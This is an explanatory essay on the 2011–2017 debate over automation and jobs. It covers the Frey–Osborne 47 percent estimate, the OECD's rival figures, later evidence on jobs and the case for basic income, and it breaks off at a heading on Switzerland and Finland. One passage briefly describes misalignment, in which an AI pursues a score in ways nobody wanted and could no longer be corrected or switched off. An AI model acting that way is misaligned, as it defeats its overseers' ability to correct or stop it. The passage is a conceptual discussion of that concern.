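# The automation and jobs debate of 2011 to 2017 and its effect on AI policy

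## The automation debate of 2011 to 2017 and the ideas it used

Between 2011 and 2017, economists, technologists and journalists argued in public over whether computers and robots would cause lasting mass unemployment. This jobs debate began with an e-book by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and continued in bestsellers, working papers, newspaper columns and, from about 2015, government reports. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced its most famous number in 2013, when they estimated that machines could in principle take over 47 percent of American jobs. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, observe that most discussions still open with estimates of this kind. The most famous remedy proposed was basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement.

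AI policy took shape in the same years, as governments began writing AI strategies at the height of the jobs debate. A much smaller group of researchers was warning at the time that advanced AI might act against human interests and escape human correction. People who work on AI policy still disagree about whether the jobs debate affected how those warnings were received.

The debate's central term, technological unemployment, predates it. The term means unemployment that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears for them. *What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) reviewed 153 articles in twelve leading journals and found that most definitions were short and imprecise. Some writers mean job losses in one trade, others mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, and few specify how long the unemployment has to last. A weaver who loses a job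 to a loom and finds another a year later can therefore be cited as evidence for or against technological unemployment.

### A recovery without hiring

The debate began when the American labour market was weak. Unemployment rose by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, the largest jump since the Second World War, and it stayed high after the recession officially ended. By 2010 business spending on equipment and software had recovered to 95 percent of its historical peak, but firms were hardly hiring. In a summary of their book *Race Against The Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) described the explanations analysts were giving. Some blamed weak demand, as in an ordinary business cycle, and others blamed a long slowdown in innovation. A third explanation, called the "end of work" after Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book, was that there was too much technology, but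 it had few supporters after decades of low unemployment.

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) found in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was slowing, and they thought weak demand might explain the unemployment after 2008 better than technology did. John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment a "new disease" in 1930, as the Depression set in, though he expected it to pass. But the scare of the 1960s came in prosperous years, and it led President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a national commission on automation in 1964. Autor (2015) recounts in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" but still recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families.

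### The case for alarm

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011. Until then they had written mostly about the benefits of computers. A New York Times story, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*, remarked on their new tone of alarm.

A run of surprises had changed Brynjolfsson and McAfee's minds. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited driving in traffic as a task that computers could not take over, since nobody could write down the rules for a left turn across oncoming cars. Six years later Google announced that its modified Priuses had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person at the wheel. In the chapter that WBUR reprinted in *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained the speed of this change with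 the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, and so on, doubling each time. The pile is unremarkable for the first thirty-two squares and absurdly large soon after. Assuming that computing power had doubled every eighteen months since 1958, when American statisticians first listed information technology as a category of investment, they calculated that it reached the second half of the board in 2006.

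Computers raise total output, but nothing guarantees that everyone shares in it. The gains go to the highly skilled, to a few "superstars" and to the owners of capital, while people whose skills a computer can match have little left to offer employers. Earlier machines also replaced workers' skills, and workers moved from farms to factories and offices, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that digital technology was improving too fast, and in too many industries at once, for skills and institutions to keep up. They insisted that they were optimists about technology, and they did not predict the end of work. They wanted better education and new kinds of business that pair people with machines. *The Second Machine Age* (2014) took the same position, arguing that there had never been a better time to have special skills or a worse time to have only ordinary ones.

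Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia and Laurence Kotlikoff of Boston University were gloomier in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, people live for two periods. The young have no skills and earn a wage, and they invest part of it in training and machines that pay off when they are old. If machines improve so that they do the work of the young but still need skilled people to run them, the wages of the young fall and the old grow rich. The young then save less, so the next generation starts in an economy with less skill and less equipment, and earns even less.

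Better machines lower the unskilled wage exactly when *a* > *b*/*θ*, where *a* measures how easily firms can swap machines for unskilled workers, *b* measures how easily they can swap the joint product of those two for skilled work, and *θ* is the share of income that goes to skilled labour. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool of economists, *a* equals *b*, and since *θ* is below one, better machines can only raise the wage. Sachs and Kotlikoff thought the convenience of this formula was part of the reason economists had long ridiculed the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In their worked example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive, the unskilled wage drops from 5.10 to 2.53, and every generation loses except the one that was already old and owned the machines.

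That example treats machines and unskilled workers as perfect substitutes, so the fall in the wage follows from the assumption. Taxing the generation that gains and sharing the revenue with later ones can leave everybody better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that under some settings large advances could raise welfare in the long run where small ones lowered it.

Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur, reached the widest conclusion. Ford (2015), in *Rise of the Robots*, argued that machines were ceasing to be tools and "turning into workers". He thought predictable jobs were at risk. If another person could learn your job by studying a full record of what you have done, an algorithm probably could too, and a university degree offers little protection. He also thought displaced workers would have nowhere to go, because earlier automation hit one sector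 at a time while information technology affects all sectors at once, and because new companies such as Google and Facebook hire few people for their size. Since most consumers spend wages, he argued, an economy that needs little labour runs short of customers. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, later got the same result in a formal model under certain conditions. *Rise of the Robots* won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year, although some of the judges disagreed with Ford's solutions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015).

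Some of Ford's numbers need qualification. He stressed that the American economy created no new jobs in the first decade of the century, but that decade ended just after a severe recession, and Autor points to the housing collapse and Chinese imports as other causes of the weak labour market. His argument from exponential growth in computing power is also shaky. Ford counted roughly 27 doublings since 1958, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee, starting from the same year, had already counted 32 by 2006. On Ford's count, the economy had not reached the second half of the chessboard when his book came out, which is a good reason to treat the board as a metaphor rather than a measurement.

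In *The rise of the robots*, the British political economist Robert Skidelsky (2013) denied that automation had caused the unemployment since 2008 but still held that "sooner or later, we will run out of jobs". He wanted a shorter working week. If a machine halves the labour that a firm needs, he asked, why not keep everyone on for half the hours?

### The economists' answer

The standard reply to these arguments starts by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. Autor (2015), in *Paradox of Abundance*, used farming as a counterexample. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. As machines made goods cheaper, households had money left for other things, which other people earned a living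 by supplying.

David Autor, an MIT labour economist, gave the fuller answer in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* A job consists of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The remaining tasks become more valuable because the finished product still depends on them. Autor borrowed economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, failure at any one task can ruin the product, so doing the other tasks more reliably raises the value of doing the last one well.

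Autor's main example was bank tellers. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers also grew, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warned against making too much of the case, because tellers shrank as a share of all workers and deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches.

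He also did not think that everyone gains from automation. A worker who can only count banknotes, or only dig with a shovel, competes directly with the machine. Even workers who do the tasks left to people may see no rise in pay if many others can do them too. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, while jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

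Autor and the pessimists disagreed mainly about how much work machines would leave for people. Autor relied on what he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, which holds that people know how to do many things they cannot put into the rules that programmers need. Looking at Google's self-driving car, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that engineers had largely met the challenge of driving. Autor noted that the car followed hand-made maps and gave control back to the driver at an unexpected detour. His description was the more accurate one for the car of that time, but his wider forecast has held up less well. He expected flexibility, judgement and common sense to remain immensely hard for machines, while granting that machine learning, in which a program infers rules from examples, might get round the paradox. His list of tacit skills included writing a persuasive paragraph,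 which AI systems now do routinely.

Rejecting the lump of labour fallacy means accepting that new work can replace lost work, but the pessimists questioned whether people would do the new work. Every earlier adjustment relied on tasks that machines could not perform. Machines that learn new tasks as quickly as displaced workers do could leave people with no work that complements them. Benzell and colleagues asked whether humans might be replaced as horses were after the invention of the internal combustion engine. Mokyr and colleagues, who were not alarmists, found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would differ, since the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read or hear. Sachs and Kotlikoff do not commit the fallacy, because everyone in their model still has a job, though at lower pay.

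Autor conceded a good deal on pay. In *Paradox of Abundance* he reported that real weekly earnings of American men with only a high-school education fell by about 15 percent between 1979 and 2012. If many less-educated young adults had left work because employers no longer wanted their skills, he wrote, that might amount to technological unemployment in practice. He also cited a February 2014 poll of leading academic economists, in which 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment. In the same poll, 43 percent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, and 28 percent disagreed. By then the serious dispute among economists was less about how many jobs there would be than about what they would pay and who would own the machines.

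### A second worry about AI

A different fear reached a wide public in the same years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if people built a machine far more capable than themselves whose goals did not match theirs. Misalignment is the usual word for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It requires no malice, since a system that maximises a score may do so in a way that nobody wanted. Control concerns are the resulting worries that advanced AI could act against human interests and that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. These problems could arise without anyone losing a job, and machines could take every job in the economy while doing exactly what their owners asked.

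The two subjects often came up together. Ford titled a chapter of his book "Super-Intelligence and the Singularity". When Worrall (2015) interviewed him for *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, a National Geographic piece, the first question was about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Ford called that "definitely science fiction", though he allowed that Hawking might have a point in the very long term. Worrall then brought up the 47 percent, and Ford replied that this issue was "not science fiction and is happening already".

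This interview is a clear example of framing, though a single interview can't establish a general pattern. Framing means choosing which problem a subject poses, which affects which remedies and institutions seem to fit. If AI is a jobs problem, labour ministries, schools and tax authorities seem best placed to deal with it, whereas a control problem seems to call for computer scientists and whoever has the power to test or stop a dangerous system.

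Crowding out is a stronger charge, because it claims that attention to one issue reduces attention to another. Anyone who makes it needs to explain what would have happened without the first issue. The economist Herbert Simon made the charge in 1966 against the automation scare of his day, which he thought "consumes worrying capacity that should be saved for real problems". Autor closed his paper by siding with Simon, and a 2013 Brookings Institution op-ed, *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*, made the same complaint about "technophobia". Simon and his successors wanted to protect attention to ordinary economic problems, not to concerns about controlling AI. They also assumed that people have a fixed amount of worry. That assumption resembles the lump of labour and may be wrong in the same way, since one alarm about AI could just as well make people readier to hear the next.

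The order of events does not settle whether the argument about jobs shaped how officials and the wider public understood the argument about control. They encountered both as arguments about AI, within a few years of each other, and the one about jobs got more attention.

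## How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent, and how the figure has fared

One Oxford working paper, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), drew much of that attention. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, an engineer who works on machine learning, estimated how many American jobs computers could take over, given recent progress in machine learning and robotics. They knew of no earlier estimate. They thought economists' usual assumption, that computers take over routine tasks a programmer can write down as rules, was out of date. They argued that, with enough data, a computer could already learn almost any task from examples, unless the task ran into one of a few engineering bottlenecks. Their estimate counts the jobs that seemed to avoid those bottlenecks.

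### From 70 occupations to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne took their descriptions of occupations from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. It has a separate list of tasks for each occupation and scores all occupations on the same scales, such as how much manual dexterity the work needs. After matching these descriptions to official employment figures, they had 702 occupations, which accounted for 138 million jobs in 2010.

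They labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the occupations they felt surest about. They worked with a group of machine learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. For each occupation they read the task descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming the necessary data existed. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland counted 37 ones, including dishwashers, cashiers, taxi drivers and loan officers. The zeros included surgeons, clergy, plumbers and fashion designers.

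Frey and Osborne then used nine O*NET scales as proxies for three bottlenecks to automation. For perception and manipulation, meaning the handling of irregular objects in untidy surroundings, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. For creative intelligence they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and for social intelligence they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. Each scale gives examples of its scores. On manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

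Frey and Osborne got from 70 labels to 702 scores with a Gaussian process classifier, which in effect fits a smooth surface to scattered examples. Each occupation is a point in a nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each scale, and 70 of the points are labelled 1 or 0. The classifier assumes that points close together should have similar values, and it calculates a number *f* for every point from the labelled points around it. The value of *f* is high among points labelled 1, low among points labelled 0, and near zero far from any labelled point. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converts *f* to a probability, so an *f* of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Because the surface can bend, the classifier can let one skill matter only when another is already high. Ordinary logistic regression can't do this because it gives each skill a fixed weight.

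The classifier also rescored the 70 labelled occupations, because Frey and Osborne treated their labels as imperfect measurements. It gave surveyors a 0.38 probability of automation, although the experts had labelled them automatable. It also classed waiters as automatable, which the experts had not.

Frey and Osborne counted any occupation scoring 0.7 or more as high risk. They added up everyone employed in those occupations in 2010 and got 47 percent of the total, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 percent fell in the medium band and 33 percent in the low band, below 0.3. How far an occupation scored above the threshold made no difference to the sum. The 47 percent includes all carpenters, who scored 0.72, but no delivery drivers, who scored 0.69 even though the experts had labelled them fully automatable.

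The total therefore depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation with slightly different employment data and got 48 percent at a cut-off of 0.7, 64 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. The method gives no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs over another.

### A measure of possibility that people read as a forecast

The 47 percent figure measures automatability, meaning what machines could technically do. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out new jobs, since they looked only at the mix of work that existed in 2010. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

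Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne went further and suggested treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations automated relatively soon. Since most scores lay near 0 or 1, they described two waves of automation with a plateau in between. But the scores estimated how likely a label was to fit an occupation, not when the occupation would be automated. Coelli and Borland pointed out that the scores probably clustered at the two ends because of the statistical model and the nearly even split of ones and zeros among the labels. If so, the plateau is not evidence about the future of technology.

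Most readers dropped the qualifications. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a sceptical article of 2022, described the claim as 47 percent of jobs at risk "between 2010 and 2030". The Oxford Martin School, where Frey worked, called it "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019). By then Osborne and Frey (2018) had objected to this reading. Replying to their critics in *Automation and the future of work*, they wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction", and complained that people had taken it to imply an "employment apocalypse". Yet Frey himself told the New Statesman in 2020 that the estimate was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

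Other researchers applied the American scores to the occupations of their own countries and got about 35 percent for Finland, 59 percent for Germany and between 45 and more than 60 percent across Europe. These figures all derive from the same 70 labels, so they don't independently confirm the American estimate. Ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper appeared, Dunn's *In an automated future, trade unions will be more important than ever* put its citations at almost 12,000, including some in official publications.

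### What the test on hidden labels proves

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by splitting the 70 labelled occupations at random into two halves, training it on one half, and checking its predictions against the labels of the other. They repeated this a hundred times. The classifier's average AUC was 0.894, against 0.827 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a classifier, given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, ranks the 1 higher, so random guessing would score 0.5.

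That is a good result, but the same people labelled both halves. If they misunderstood what accountants do, the classifier would learn the mistake from one half and score well by repeating it on the other. The test shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine skill scores, but not that machines could do the jobs. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can judge that until it happens.

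Coelli and Borland thought the labelling was the weakest part of the method. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the O*NET list for that occupation includes interviewing staff and advising managers on financial controls. The labelling question also told the experts to assume that the data existed, but collecting data is a large part of many skilled workers' jobs. The experts labelled thirteen non-routine office or professional occupations as fully automatable, and in twelve of those, getting information was at least as important as in the average occupation.

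Part of this criticism is now out of date. In 2019 Coelli and Borland could still say that interpreting information was usually considered beyond AI, but language models now do it routinely. The experts' label for accountants may turn out to be right, but it would still be a lucky guess, since they were supposed to be judging the equipment of 2013.

A deeper problem is that, in the published results, manual dexterity averages 22 in the low-risk occupations and 36 in the high-risk ones. If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need more of it should be harder to automate. Coelli and Borland found that the reversed pattern arises partly because jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the classifier rates jobs with low social and creative scores as automatable. A real bottleneck should block automation on its own, however easy the rest of the job is, and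 it's unclear whether the classifier allows for this.

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey cited waiters as evidence that the classifier could predict automation better than the experts. It had classified waiters' jobs as automatable, and they wrote that "it was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. One chain is thin evidence about a whole occupation, and Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

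### Nine percent from the same labels

The best-known rival estimate, 9 percent for the United States, came from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that machines replace tasks and that people with the same job title do different tasks.

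Arntz and colleagues started from the 2013 probabilities and attached them to American workers in an OECD survey, in which people report what they do at work. They asked no experts to rate anything, although people often describe their method as a rating of individual jobs. The survey used broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several of the 702 occupations. They repeatedly recalculated the weights on these matches to favor whichever best fit the worker's answers. They then estimated how the probability varies with people's reported tasks, education, pay, sex and type of employer, and used this to calculate a new probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability of at least 0.7. Across 21 countries the average was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

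Their examples make the idea plausible. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98 percent in the 2013 paper, but only 24 percent of them worked without group work or face-to-face contact. The share was 4 percent among retail salespeople, who scored 92 percent.

An invented town shows how much this can change a total. It has 100 workers, 50 clerks and 50 care workers. Ten of the clerks sit at a screen all day, and a machine could almost certainly do their jobs. The other forty also deal with customers, which makes their jobs harder to automate. The clerks' average score is 0.71.

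| Workers | Score by occupation | Score by job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clerks who only work at a screen | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 40 clerks who also deal with customers | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 50 care workers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of the town at 0.7 or above | 50 percent | 10 percent |

Both columns cover the same workers and have the same town-wide average score, about 0.41. The totals differ because the clerks' average is just above the line, while most clerks' own scores are just below it. Scoring by job can also give a higher figure. If half the clerks scored 0.95 and half scored 0.43, their average would be 0.69. Scoring by occupation would then count nobody as high risk, while scoring by job would count 25 people.

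A low total can also result from data that don't distinguish well between occupations. Suppose a survey groups bookkeepers, who score 0.95, with office managers, who score 0.35, and has too few questions to tell them apart. A model would then score everyone in the group near 0.65. The bookkeepers would no longer be counted as high-risk, even though no one had found a task in their jobs that a machine can't do.

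The main dispute is over which of these effects explains the 9 percent. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) reported that allowing for different tasks within occupations, with everything else the same, cut the share of American jobs at high risk from 38 percent to 9. Coelli and Borland, who were critical of the 47 percent figure, thought the blurring of occupations in the survey data mattered more. The data had only 39 occupational groups, and its fixed list of tasks could not capture the differences between the occupations inside each group.

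Osborne and Frey made a similar objection and added another. Because the Mannheim model included personal characteristics, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would be rated safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven taxis for decades. They also doubted that cashiers or truck drivers differ much from one another. Even where their jobs do differ, firms can simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different work in different soils, yet nearly all farms in rich countries ended up with tractors.

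I would not treat either number as the corrected version of the other.

 Both start from the 70 labels of 2013, so neither adds a new judgement about what machines can do.

In a later OECD study, *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) changed the model again. They used finer occupational groups and only tasks that matched the original bottlenecks, leaving out characteristics such as sex and education. According to IZA World of Labor (2018), they estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, held by more than 66 million workers, had a risk of automation above the 70 percent cut-off. Hyee, in a later OECD paper, gives the figure for the United States as 10 percent. Another 32 percent of jobs across the 32 countries had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so lowering the cut-off to 50 percent would raise the OECD's figure from 14 to 46 percent.

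Osborne and Frey replied that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting labels withheld from it. That is true, but the comparison measures agreement with their own labels, so it doesn't show which total is closer to the truth. The press was no more careful with the lower numbers than with the higher one. The OECD had called 14 percent of jobs "highly automatable", but Robotics and Automation News ran the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018).

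### What happened to the jobs

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measured how industrial robots affected employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It compared local labour markets that had many jobs in industries adopting robots quickly with those that had few. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total effect was close to these figures.

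Germany installed many more robots for its size than the United States. Dauth and colleagues (2017), in *German Robots*, found that manufacturing lost jobs there but that gains in services made up for them. These studies support the pessimists in that robots did displace workers and, in the United States, lowered pay, but the losses were far too small to cause mass unemployment. The studies also concern one type of machine, used mainly in factories, and offer little evidence about software that can read and write.

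Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 paper's scores with employment growth in the same occupations from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent and the rest by about 11 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label, and occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. But most of this link disappeared once they accounted for the older division between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, and the other groups by 11 or 12 percent. The number of personal care aides, an occupation with a score of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

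Five years is a short test of a claim about "a decade or two", and rising employment in a job doesn't prove that machines can't do it, because an ageing population can need more carers regardless of what robots can do. However, the comparison does undermine the claim that the 2013 scores improved on the economists' existing approach.

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used the OECD's risk scores and found a clearer gap over a longer period in 21 countries. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and by 18 percent in low-risk ones, and total employment rose in every country. Marrison's summary of the study reported worse prospects for some groups, including clerical staff and metal and machinery workers. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for predicting which jobs would grow slowly, but very little use for predicting how many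 would disappear.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead tracked the specific occupations that writers on automation often cited as doomed. Its data went back to 1999, with projections to 2029, and gave little support to the idea that job losses were speeding up. Some of the examples were also too broad. Writers often spoke of three million truck drivers, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove vehicles such as cement mixers, which rarely travel the long motorway routes that suit self-driving vehicles. The data end before language models came into wide use.

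Frey and Osborne revisited their bottlenecks to automation in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They accepted that language models had weakened two of them, creativity and social intelligence, at least where people interact through a screen. They thought that face-to-face contact would keep its value, and that the new tools might often lower the skill a job requires and bring in more competitors rather than replace workers outright.

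### Language models as judges of tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) returned to O*NET to study language models, but asked a narrower question about each task, which was whether a model could halve the time it takes without any loss of quality. They counted tasks that a model could speed up by itself separately from tasks that would need extra software built around the model. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both answered the question.

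"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. It does not predict that exposed jobs will disappear. It found that for about 80 percent of American workers, language models could affect at least a tenth of their tasks, and for about 19 percent, at least half. The models alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks, and with extra software between 47 and 56 percent. The 47 matches Frey and Osborne's figure only by coincidence, since their 2013 figure counts whole jobs that machines could take over and the 2023 figure counts tasks that people could do faster.

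The ranking of occupations changed a great deal between the 2013 and 2023 studies. Frey and Osborne had given mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation and writers 0.038, and had found that low-paid workers faced the greatest risk. In 2023, human raters judged every task of mathematicians and writers to be exposed once extra software was included, and exposure tended to rise with pay. Dishwashers, whom experts had labelled fully automatable in 2013, had no exposed tasks. The rankings differ partly because the 2023 study left out robots, and partly because of a mistaken guess in 2013 about which human skills would be hard to automate.

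Like earlier methods, the new one is limited by its reliance on judgments about what a machine can do. The human raters were familiar with the models but not necessarily with the occupations. Using a model as the rater makes it practical to repeat the work for thousands of tasks, but its judgments about occupations such as nursing or plumbing aren't necessarily reliable.

Some later researchers have therefore looked at what people do with the models. Handa and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, sorted conversations with Anthropic's Claude by the O*NET task they resembled, and found that people used it for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined such records with the 2023 ratings, and found that people used the models for much less of the work than was possible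 according to the ratings.

In October 2025 the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, returned to counting lost jobs. They used ChatGPT to assess federal job descriptions and concluded that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including 89 percent of fast-food and counter workers. This estimate has the faults of the 47 percent figure without its caution. It attaches a date to a judgement of technical possibility, and that judgement comes from a chatbot whose answers cannot yet be checked against outcomes.

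### Measured effects by late 2026

Exposure scores are more useful for grouping jobs so that researchers can compare what happens to each group. Before language models, these comparisons showed little. Across 23 OECD countries, exposure to the AI of 2012 to 2019 had no clear relation to employment growth.

The strongest evidence of a change concerns young workers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found no general loss of jobs but put employment in this group 19 percent below that of its peers.

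The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total employment. Employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer newcomers, which would take years to show up in the overall figures.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. A weak economy is one possibility, since it tends to hurt people looking for a first job before others. It is a less convincing explanation for the American and French findings, because they compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones. Those comparisons could still mislead if the exposed industries had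 other reasons to cut back, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

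## The revival of basic income as an answer to automation

Basic income is much older than the jobs debate. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed giving every person a sum of money at twenty-one, funded by a tax on inherited land, because he thought the earth had originally belonged to everyone. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs later defended basic income as a source of freedom, because a secure income lets people turn down a bad job or spend a year on something no employer would pay for. Other supporters mainly wanted to reduce poverty without making poor people prove their need to an official. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman proposed a similar policy, the negative income tax, under which people below a set income receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax.

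Johnson's commission had already linked a guaranteed income to automation in the 1960s, and the idea returned after 2013. According to an article from the Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that studies the idea, some recent converts had lost patience with a welfare system that copes badly with irregular work, while others expected robots to leave many people without jobs. The robot argument became fashionable, according to the article, after estimates such as Frey and Osborne's. Robert Skidelsky joined the American economist Paul Krugman in calling for a guaranteed income in Project Syndicate's *Playing by the Rules*. Brynjolfsson thought a basic income would eventually be necessary, and Ford wanted one that began at a low level, according to Naked Capitalism's *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State* (2017).

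### The argument and its weak points

The argument from automation has five steps:

1. Most people live on wages, either their own or a relative's.
2. Machines will take over so much work that many people who want a job won't find one that pays enough to live on.
3. The economy will produce at least as much as before, but the proceeds will go to whoever owns the machines.
4. Welfare systems assume that anyone fit to work can find a job, so they pay only people who can't work or who show that they are looking.
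5. Once there are too few jobs, those conditions make no sense, and the state should pay everyone without conditions.

A World Economic Forum article (2016) compared the fourth step to a game of musical chairs with too few chairs. Ford's point about firms running short of customers gives employers a reason to agree.

The World Economic Forum article called the whole argument false and an obstacle to useful reform. It argued that under capitalism, better technology leads to more products rather than more leisure, so jobs will not run out. Employment has so far grown even in jobs rated as high-risk, which favours this objection. Supporters can answer that they are arguing for basic income as insurance. The University of Bath's *Automation and labour market change may make basic income a reality* (2019) presents a universal payment as the most flexible policy because nobody knows what the labour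 market will look like. That is a better argument than a forecast of mass unemployment, but it makes basic income less urgent.

People could accept the forecast and still prefer another remedy. Skidelsky also wanted shorter working hours. Frey told the New Statesman that he saw no reason to make basic income universal, that replacing existing welfare with it would worsen inequality, and that he preferred Friedman's negative income tax.

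A basic income and a negative income tax can leave people with the same amount of money. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of €600 a month and pays 40 percent tax on all other income. A person with no earnings ends up with €600. Someone earning €1,500 pays €600 in tax and breaks even, and anyone earning more pays more in tax than they receive. A negative income tax with a €600 floor and the same 40 percent rate gives each of these people the same final income. The total cost of a basic income looks very large because the government pays everyone the full sum and then taxes much of it back. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it.

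Cost is still a serious objection. Kangas's *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment* describes simulations that researchers ran while planning a national trial. A basic income of €1,000 a month would triple Finland's spending on income transfers, and €1,500 would quadruple it. The larger payment would cut the share of low-income households from 14.1 percent to 4.8 percent. At €550 a month, a flat tax of 43 percent on other income would cover the cost, but inequality would hardly change. Whether Frey's worry about inequality is justified therefore depends on the size of the payment and on which benefits it replaces.

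To measure work incentives, the researchers also calculated how much of a new wage a single unemployed person would lose to higher taxes and lower benefits. Someone who took a job paying €500 a month would keep about €315 under the existing rules, €133 with a basic income of €1,000 and €45 with one of €1,500. But a person whose pay rose from €1,000 to €2,000 would lose 81 percent of the raise under the existing system and 60 percent with the €1,000 basic income.

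These calculations assume that taxes on earnings pay for much of the scheme. If machines took most jobs, there would be few earnings to tax, and the money would have to come from profits or property. But the objection about incentives would matter less, because there is little point in pushing people towards jobs that don't exist. That objection matters most in the years before then, when machines have replaced some workers but employers still need the rest.

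### Switzerland votes and Finland runs a trial

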